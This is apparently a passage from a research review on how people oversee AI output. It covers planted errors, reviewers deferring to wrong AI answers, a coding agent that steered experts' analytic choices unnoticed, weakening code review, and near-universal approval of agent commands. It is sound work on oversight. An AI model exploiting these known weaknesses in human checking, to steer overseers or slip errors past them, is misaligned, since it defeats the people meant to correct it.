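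*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system of fictitious threats, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and the authorities keep performance data secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fictitious threats help screeners find real ones or what drawbacks they have.

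Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four laboratory experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T and circled it after the student answered. With or without the extra images, students reported a T in fewer than 2.2% of the images that had none.

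In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted letter was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. When both letters were planted, detection of each improved roughly in proportion to how often it was planted. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at letters resembling the one they had seen most often in the planted images and did not search more of each image overall, which may explain this pattern.

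The fourth experiment tested whether people need to be told about the planted targets they miss. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted images and the other in 20%. Students' detection of the common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not significant. Planting helped students find the common letter even without feedback, so much of the benefit probably came from making targets seem less rare. With feedback, planting may also have helped slightly with the less common letter.

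The planted images added to the time students spent. They made up a quarter of the images in this experiment, and students also spent about 5% longer on images without a target.

Chen and Howe found a much larger downside in a simulation of breast screening. They wanted to replace Australia's practice of having two radiologists read every scan. Only one would read each real image, and the time saved would be spent on planted targets, about 71 for every 100 real images. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the plan in advance, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

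Chen and Howe found that planting targets produced more hits and more false alarms than double reading, but they found no convincing evidence that it increased sensitivity. In their first experiment, participants took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, up from 13.5. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, only about a dozen people read the images in each experiment, and two earlier studies with professional cytologists and baggage screeners had found that bursts of frequent targets did raise sensitivity. Becker and colleagues' low false alarm rates also suggest an increase in sensitivity, but false alarms were so rare in their easy task that they could not calculate sensitivity properly.

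These experiments did not measure trust, but the effect on it should depend on what reviewers learn about the planted errors. If someone adds 10 planted errors to every 100 outputs of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who cannot tell planted errors from real ones will see an error rate of 10%. The reviewer may become more vigilant, but will trust the AI far too little. Revealing each planted error straight after the reviewer's decision, as airports do, should largely avoid this. Chen and Howe's participants shifted their criterion even though they knew about the planting from the start, so secrecy doesn't seem to be essential.

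Reviewers of AI output could work with planted errors too, as the job candidates did in Peh and colleagues' test. Keeping reviewers alert this way would be harder than testing them, because the planted errors have to resemble real ones. Becker and colleagues doubt that airports can plant enough kinds of threat to cover everything a passenger might carry, and an AI's mistakes are probably at least as varied. For example, wrong totals and misspelt names are easy to insert into a draft contract, but a reviewer who sees many of them may start looking for those and get no better at noticing that a liability clause protects the wrong party.

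### How far the extra vigilance reaches

Extra vigilance may fade with the number of uneventful checks rather than with time, which could explain why the monitoring and search experiments seem to disagree about how long it lasts. Manzey and colleagues' students were still checking more two hours after a single failure, but they made only 20 diagnoses in that time. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect of a burst of frequent targets fades within a few dozen trials, which can take only minutes. If the number of checks is what matters, a lawyer who reviews two AI drafts a week might stay careful for months after catching an error, while a content moderator who reviews hundreds of AI decisions a day might return to normal within hours.

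The experiments show more consistently that people become more likely to catch the kind of error they have already seen. Missed alarms made people watch for other missed alarms, false diagnoses made them verify other diagnoses, and planted Ts helped them find Ts. A user who catches an assistant miscounting a packing list will therefore probably count the next list, but has little reason to read a liability clause more closely unless they suspect that the cause of the miscount could also affect the clause.

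## Experiments in which people check the output of current AI

Users can learn from an error only if they notice it. Students in the monitoring experiments could confirm every fault by opening the right gauges, but people who check a current AI's answers often have no equally definite way to confirm an error. Recent experiments have found that people miss many of a current AI's errors, and that help from the AI can make them miss more. These experiments provide less evidence about learning, because their designs do not isolate how catching one error affects the chance of catching the next.

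### An AI that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw each recommendation before they listened. The other half classified the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

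Physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The recordings had not become harder, since the researchers had piloted them for similar difficulty and the second group's unaided first answers did not get significantly worse. Many of the AI's errors were detectable, because physicians got those recordings right before they saw the recommendation. From the second block on, physicians with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than physicians alone.

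In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time. Because there were only two possible answers, participants' accuracy of 58% is also the share of wrong recommendations they rejected, and they accepted the other 42%. In the first block, accepting every recommendation would have given them 90%, but they scored 81%. They must therefore have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the single wrong one.

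Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues describe no feedback on individual answers, and without it participants who disagree with the AI can't tell who is wrong. Suppose a physician working alone judges 70% of recordings correctly and believes that the AI judges 96% correctly. If their errors are independent, the physician should expect the AI to be right in 91% of their disagreements, so deferring is sensible given that belief. The participants seem to have doubted themselves in this way. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although the answers were as good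 as before.

Participants could still have noticed the decline from the number of disagreements. Over ten recordings, the physician in this example should disagree about three times with an AI that is 96% accurate and about seven times with one that is always wrong. An overseer who keeps count can therefore detect a large drop in accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Participants who had committed to a first answer were best placed to notice the change, yet only three people in each group said, without being asked, that reliability had fallen.

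By the start of the last block, everyone had received 10 wrong recommendations out of 30. The researchers did not analyse whether people who rejected more of these also caught more errors later. Reliability fell in the same order for everyone, so comparing blocks would not separate learning from fatigue or from changes in the errors themselves.

### What an average can hide

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used real output from current models, whereas the heart-sound AI's failure was staged. The study, led by Sampura Research with a co-author from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. Some worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet,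 each with a short rationale. A third group worked through subtasks that Google's model Gemini had often already filled in. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three raters.

Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. The table splits the first two figures by whether Sonnet had answered the question correctly when tested alone. Its figures are per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates.

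| Sonnet's own answer | Questions | Raters right without help | Raters right with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 (76%) | 546 (84%) |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 (37%) | 71 (21%) |
| All | 1,000 | 625 (62.5%) | 617 (61.7%) |

With Sonnet's help, raters gave 48 more correct answers when Sonnet was right and 56 fewer when it was wrong, so the total hardly changed. With Gemini's help, raters' accuracy similarly rose by 11.5 points when Gemini was right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when it was wrong.

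These changes nearly cancel out for someone who only wants answers, but not for an overseer. Sonnet gets the questions in the first row right without any human, so a reviewer can only help with those in the second row, where the number of right answers fell by 44%.

The 21% only approximates the rate at which raters caught errors, because Shi and colleagues sorted the questions by how the models had done in a separate test, not by the output the raters saw. In two of the eight sets of questions, the tested models could search the web while the assisting ones could not. The researchers also ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot establish that they assigned raters at random. But the unaided raters did better on one kind of question and worse on the other, as one would expect if assistance pulled people towards the model's answers. If the unaided raters had simply been better,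 they should have done better on both kinds.

An earlier, smaller study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder effect on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI was right, but did not meaningfully raise it when the AI was wrong.

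Showing raters a list of alternative answers did little to help them spot errors in Shi and colleagues' study. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer picked the right one in a set of questions about lying models, and 16% did in a set about which reply a person would prefer. Choosing at random from the list would have been right at least a third of the time. The order was random and the raters did not know which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they were not just deferring to its ranking. Either Sonnet's rationale for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or the questions misled both people and Sonnet.

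Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they were more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that they had become more inclined to accept plans in general.

Without help, a group of three raters got the right answer on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, which also indicates how many of these errors were detectable. Shi and colleagues describe no feedback to raters and did not estimate order effects, so their results don't show whether anyone improved after catching an error.

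People's unaided judgements were valuable partly because their mistakes differed from the models'. If a perfect selector had picked the right answer whenever either source gave one, a human paired with one of the models would have reached 78–79% accuracy, compared with 75% for the two models together. Assistance made people's errors overlap more with the model's, and in Kong and colleagues' model, such overlap limits the value of a second opinion.

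No one has yet found a reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tried many rules, mostly based on confidence, across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and other settings. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

### Explanations and displays of confidence

Giving reviewers more than the AI's answer may help them correct its errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 university students ten visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. In the groups with AI support, the AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students who saw its answer with a fluent written explanation corrected 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), while those who saw its answer with a probability for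 each option corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). To correct an error, students had to choose the right option, which is harder than just rejecting the wrong one.

This evidence against explanations is weaker than it looks, because the difference across the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and the comparison mixed two AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, wrote the explanations, while a specialised neural network supplied the probabilities, and one system's wrong answers may have been more convincing than the other's. Students without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so most could not have found the errors by working out the answers themselves.

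The results were different for ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, again six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
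| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

The advantage in accuracy is clear, but the advantage in correcting errors is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, and it seems too large for error correction. A simple chi-squared test on the numbers of corrected errors, treating all the answers as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.07. In both experiments, the evidence that the form of support changed how many errors people corrected is therefore suggestive at best.

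If the reversal is real, it may come from how well the added information exposed errors. Readers can find the faulty step in a verbal argument about a verbal problem more easily than in a verbal description of shapes. The specialised network also often spread its probabilities over several options, so people could see that the answer was uncertain, whereas ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues note that the two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate one cause. They do not mention any feedback on individual answers, and they did not analyse whether correcting one error helped with later ones.

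A confidence display can be no more reliable than the model's stated confidence. Shi and colleagues measured how well the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough to help a reviewer decide what to check first, but a reviewer who skipped every confident answer would miss many errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident errors can also lower trust for the rest of a session.

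Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students solved each visual puzzle in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw an explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar effect for an interface for reviewing AI agents that operate a computer. Users found errors faster and were more confident in their verdicts, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

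Earlier work had found the same weakness. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports an experiment with 136 people in which those who were more satisfied with explanations and trusted the AI more tended to perform worse. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

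### Forming a view first

Another remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, so that they have something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such measures in a task about replacing ingredients in meals. When the AI was wrong, people under cognitive forcing did significantly better than people who simply received its suggestion with an explanation. But they did worse than people who had no AI, so the measures prevented only part of the harm from its bad advice.

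*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians and lay people both deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

Schlicker and colleagues expected the same result but did not find it. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, physicians who answered before seeing the recommendation got 52% right in the end, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The difference between the groups varied significantly from block to block (p = 0.037). For the last block alone, a t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval for the effect of answering first from 27 points worse to 2 points better. Answering first is therefore unlikely to have helped much in that block, but the evidence that it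 does harm is weak.

It is less clear why answering first failed. Physicians who answered first repeatedly saw the AI contradict them, and they believed it was 96% accurate. They may have concluded that they were bad at the task. If so, answering first could work better for people who know how good their own judgement is, or who have not read a high accuracy figure beforehand.

People who are less sure of their first answer are also more likely to switch to the AI's. In Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment, when students' first answer conflicted with the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. But keeping an answer helps only if it is right, and confidence does not reliably show that it is.

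Experts change their minds too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professionals analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end a programme that advised farms. The analysis required four choices between defensible options, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

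Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time, so its preference determined about 72% of these choices. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other side than when it agreed with them. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant (17 points, p = 0.069).

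Both options were defensible, so these participants did not miss any errors by agreeing with the AI. Deferring may even have been wise. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The finding matters for oversight because people did not seem to notice the AI's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. Feedback could not correct them because there was no right answer, and people who don't realise they have deferred have no reason to reconsider how much they defer.

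Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 of the 50 participants had already started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study. The late registration probably doesn't explain the effect on the four choices, because the effect is so large.

### Checking against something solid

AI assistance can make reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt, 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They were also faster on most requirements. Any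 rise in their confidence was modest and matched the rise in accuracy.

A reviewer can check a balance or an address against the documents in the case. For many of Shi and colleagues' questions, such as whether a chatbot is lying, there is no equally reliable source to check. This may explain why assistance helped with court files, but reviewers could still have done worse with assistance in the cases that the assistant got wrong, which the averages wouldn't show.

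Shi and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's evidence instead of its conclusions. They cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. An assistant reviewing a contract, for example, could quote the clauses relevant to liability and let the lawyer decide whether the liability cap protects the right party.

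Reviewers also need to understand the evidence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals with different levels of data-science skill using the same AI agent for a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less. The sample is small, and people who chose to delegate more may also have differed in other ways.

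### Mistaking right answers for errors

Experts who catch many of an AI's errors may still misjudge how often it fails. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate videos of teaching. Experts rejected 44% of the outputs in which the researchers had planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.13 and a criterion of +0.72, so the experts could tell wrong outputs from right ones to some extent but were reluctant to reject outputs.

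Suppose reviewers with the same rates check 100 outputs from an AI, 10 of which are wrong. They will reject about 4 wrong outputs and 9 right ones. About two-thirds of their rejections are therefore mistakes, like those of Papenmeier and colleagues' participants, who rejected correct labels on ambiguous sentences. If the AI improves until only 1 output in 100 is wrong, they will still reject about 10. Judging by their own verdicts, they would think the AI's errors had fallen from 13 to 10, when they had actually fallen from 10 to 1.

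If someone told these reviewers which of their rejections were right, they would learn that 4 of the 13 were justified in the first case and almost none in the second. They would still not know about the errors they had accepted unless someone also checked a sample of the outputs they had approved.

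## Evidence from AI in everyday use

People who use AI at work often choose their own tools, see many errors and bear the consequences, which few participants in experiments do. Records of this use could show whether the laboratory findings hold elsewhere, but they are harder to interpret. People who dislike a tool tend to stop using it, so its experienced users don't represent everyone who tried it. The tools also improve, so someone who checks less after a year may be responding sensibly to a better system. The records also omit errors that nobody noticed. If a team used to find 40 errors a month in its AI's work and now finds 20, the AI may be making half as many errors, or the team may be catching half as large a share of them.

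### Using a tool one distrusts

Surveys of software developers give the longest record of trust and use. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72.0% to 59.7%. Shein (2025) reported in *Stack Overflow* that distrust of the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46% over the same year. The 2025 survey added a neutral option, which could explain some of the fall in trust. It could not explain the rise in distrust, because a neutral option should have reduced both.

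This trend did not continue in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, in which 62.0% of developers viewed AI tools favourably and 21.5% unfavourably, close to the 59.7% and 20.4% of the year before. The survey changed the possible answers to its question about trust, so those results can't be compared with earlier ones. Only 12.3% said they did not trust AI for most work tasks, but someone who trusts output only after checking it might have chosen "distrust" in 2025. The survey therefore gives no good evidence about how trust has changed since it fell between 2024 and 2025.

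Google's DORA survey of software teams found a similar gap between use and trust in 2025. Use of AI had risen from 76% to 90% in a year, according to TechTarget, but only 24% of respondents trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal", and 30% trusted it little or not at all. The DORA report called this a "trust paradox", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever*.

Using an AI tool despite distrusting it can make sense. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code, or 10 minutes to get it from an AI and test it. If the code fails the test, the developer writes it by hand. Using the AI then saves time on average as long as it is right more than one time in six. Even if it fails half the time, the average time falls from 60 minutes to 40. If getting and testing the code took 45 minutes, the AI would have to be right more than 75% of the time. People's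 use of a tool may therefore depend more on how easily they can check its output than on how much they trust it.

This reasoning holds only if people do check and their checks work. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers in 2026 and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it to a project. Part of that gap may be harmless, since a developer who has slight doubts about all AI code can reasonably skip the check on a trivial change. But 38% said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, which gives them a reason to skip checks on more significant changes too.

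### From approving each step to interrupting

In February 2026, Anthropic analysed logs of how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked for permission before each action. New users let it approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's interpretation that people stop approving each step, let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

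The first half of Anthropic's interpretation is well supported. The second half is less certain, because users who turn approvals off can no longer object by refusing an action, only by interrupting. Suppose a new user refuses 6 actions and interrupts 5 times in 100 steps, then later turns approvals off and interrupts 9 times in 100 steps. Interruptions have nearly doubled, but total objections have fallen from 11 to 9. Testing the interpretation would require counts of both refusals and interruptions for the same users.

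Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of all interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If the 32% applies to new and experienced users alike, new users interrupted to give context or corrections about 1.6 times per 100 steps, and experienced users about 2.9 times.

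Experience may not have caused the change. People who like to give an agent freedom may simply use it more, and those who had bad early sessions may have left before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. It also reports that interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean the agent improved, staff paid less attention, or both.

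Later figures suggest that approving each step was not a thorough check to begin with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

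The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This fits the prevalence effect seen in searches for rare targets. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers might have been more careful with projects of their own, where a deleted file would have mattered to them, but they would have to be much more careful for a 13.6% catch rate to be reassuring.

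The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and rejecting one can prevent an hour of wasted work. Some of these rejections must have been changes of mind or matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. The rejections do show that people who approve nearly every command still object to some of what the agent proposes.

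Turning off approvals may therefore give up less protection than it seems to. But users have to notice when they need to step in, and these figures do not show that experienced users notice more of the agent's errors than new users do. Experienced users have seen more errors but also many more successes, which could explain why further errors do not make them go back to approving each step.

### Code review when output doubles

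Colleagues usually review a programmer's proposed changes before adding them to a shared project. This gives software firms a second check on AI-written code and a detailed record of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

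| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as AI-written | near 0% | about 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. It should have risen if AI had been adding many obvious faults to the code while people reviewed less of it. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may not have been catching much. But developers can reverse a change only after someone has found a fault in it, and He and colleagues point out that the measure misses many defects and does not account for code that is hard to maintain. The slight fall is therefore good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but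 only weak evidence against a slow decline.

A shortage of time seems to explain the thinner reviews better than automation complacency does. The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, but because the total tripled, the number of such changes still grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, or slightly more per reviewer than before. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

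Reviewers were not noticeably more lenient towards AI either. After the target was set, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments than similar-sized changes by the same author in the same month, and were about as likely to get a human review. The company applied the label itself, perhaps unevenly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Other projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. It compares how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines with the rate for all changes in early 2024. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with traceable AI use and 46% for changes without it, although some of the latter probably contained AI-written code too. Because comments fell so far on both, growing trust in AI code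 can't be the whole explanation.

Reviewers in open-source projects sometimes focus their scrutiny on the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Changes from contributors who owned little of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. One would expect reviewers to be more careful with these contributors, who hardly know the code and are less likely to spot an AI's mistakes in it.

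These records do not show whether reviewers check more or less carefully right after they see an error. Researchers could test this by comparing a person's reviews before and after a colleague reverses a change that person approved. There is even less evidence outside software. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that bored staff miss mistakes made by AI models that are usually right. This worry is consistent with the monitoring experiments, but it is not a measurement of what bank staff miss.

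### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and litigants have kept filing citations invented by AI despite unusually clear warnings to the profession. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. Newspapers around the world covered the story. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions dealing with material invented by AI.

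The count could have risen even if the publicity made people more careful. If ten times as many people use AI to draft filings and the share who skip the check falls by half, the number of bad filings still rises fivefold. Courts have also become more alert to invented citations, so they probably catch a larger share. Many of the entries involve people who represented themselves. They may never have heard of the New York case and may find it harder to look up a citation.

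Still, a lawyer can check whether a case exists in a few minutes, and missing a fake can damage a career. One reason some lawyers don't check may be that they have only been warned about invented cases and haven't come across one themselves. In Bahner and colleagues' training experiment, a warning prepared people for a missed alarm much less well than first-hand experience did.

An invented citation also looks just like a real one until someone searches for it. If 1% of an assistant's citations are invented and each brief contains 20 citations, about 18% of briefs will contain at least one invented citation. A lawyer who files five such briefs without checking has a 37% chance of citing no invented cases. A lawyer who does cite one may still hear nothing if neither the judge nor the other side looks it up. Either way, the lawyer comes to believe that skipping the check is safe. By contrast,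 anyone who packs from the miscounted packing list will eventually notice that an item is missing.

### Estimates that drivers could compare with their pay

Gig drivers for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash can compare a forecast of their earnings with what they are paid. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers an AI tool that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn, and repeatedly measured their trust in it. As in the laboratory, drivers who thought the estimates were accurate trusted the tool more and were more willing to rely on it. The study used the drivers' own impressions of accuracy, so some may have thought the estimates were more accurate because they already trusted the tool.

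The tool came in four versions. Some drivers saw a single figure for the week, and some saw a figure for each day. Others saw a range from a bad outcome (the 10th percentile of earnings) to a good one (the 90th). Ranges raised trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to lower it by drawing attention to how wrong the tool could be.

One explanation is that a range changes what counts as an error. A driver who earns $520 will see a forecast of $600 as wrong, but not a forecast of $450 to $750. If the percentiles are right, about 80% of results will fall inside the range, whereas almost none will match a single figure exactly. The forecasts are no better, but the driver sees fewer errors and has a fairer idea of what the tool can do. A developer could also abuse this by avoiding errors with a range too wide to be useful.

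The fourth version of the tool described the range as what an average driver following the schedule would earn, rather than what "you will earn". Both this hedged wording and estimates for each day made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when they had little trust in it. So the gap between trust and use is not limited to programmers. But Chen and colleagues measured willingness to rely, and a driver who agrees to a schedule may still not work it. The comparisons between versions also rest on small groups, because the study had four versions and only 51 drivers.

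### Waymo and the closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026) reported these events alongside the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

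On one view, California overreacted to a conspicuous but harmless mistake. Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that comparable human drivers would have. If the same holds on freeways, every trip that moves from a Waymo to a human driver becomes over five times as likely to end in an injury crash. People drive into roadworks too, and no state responds by closing its freeways to human drivers. On this view, California judged a machine's error more harshly than a human's, as participants did in some of the story experiments, and more people would be injured as a result.

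The other view is that the mistake was evidence of something the average could not show. One person driving into a closure is little evidence about other drivers, but Waymo's cars run on the same software. The fairer comparison is with a single driver who has done something alarming, and states do suspend such drivers' licences. The 82% is also an average over all kinds of driving. Closures make up so little of it that software could handle them badly and still have nearly the same crash record.

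Suppose that before the incident, a regulator thought there was a 5% chance that the software generally fails to recognise freeway closures. Suppose also that the cars would enter half the closures they meet if it does, and one in a thousand if it doesn't. Even if the regulator counts the whole incident as one observation, because the cars were all making the same mistake, the chance of a general failure rises from 5% to 96%. The numbers are invented, but large changes to them would not alter the conclusion. With a starting chance of 1%, the result would still be 83%. Nobody was hurt this time, but a closure may have workers on foot in it.

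The second view seems to explain better what the error meant, but it does not settle whether a ban was the best response. That also depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, which an average over all its miles doesn't measure. The ban's scope did at least match the evidence, since it covered the roads where the cars had failed and left them running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The ban would be much harder to defend if it stayed in force after Waymo had shown that its cars recognise closures.

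## What the findings imply for overseeing AI that rarely errs visibly

Waymo's cars made a conspicuous mistake, which gave the regulator evidence to act on. People who oversee a system that seldom errs visibly have much less evidence for deciding how closely to check it. An occasional silly mistake might help them by showing that the system can fail, or it might mislead them about where the risks are.

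### Whether small slips help or harm

The argument for visible slips is that they remind people to check. Someone who catches an assistant miscounting the items on a packing list remembers that it makes mistakes, carefully reads the next contract it drafts and finds the faulty liability clause. If the count had been right, they would have skimmed the contract.

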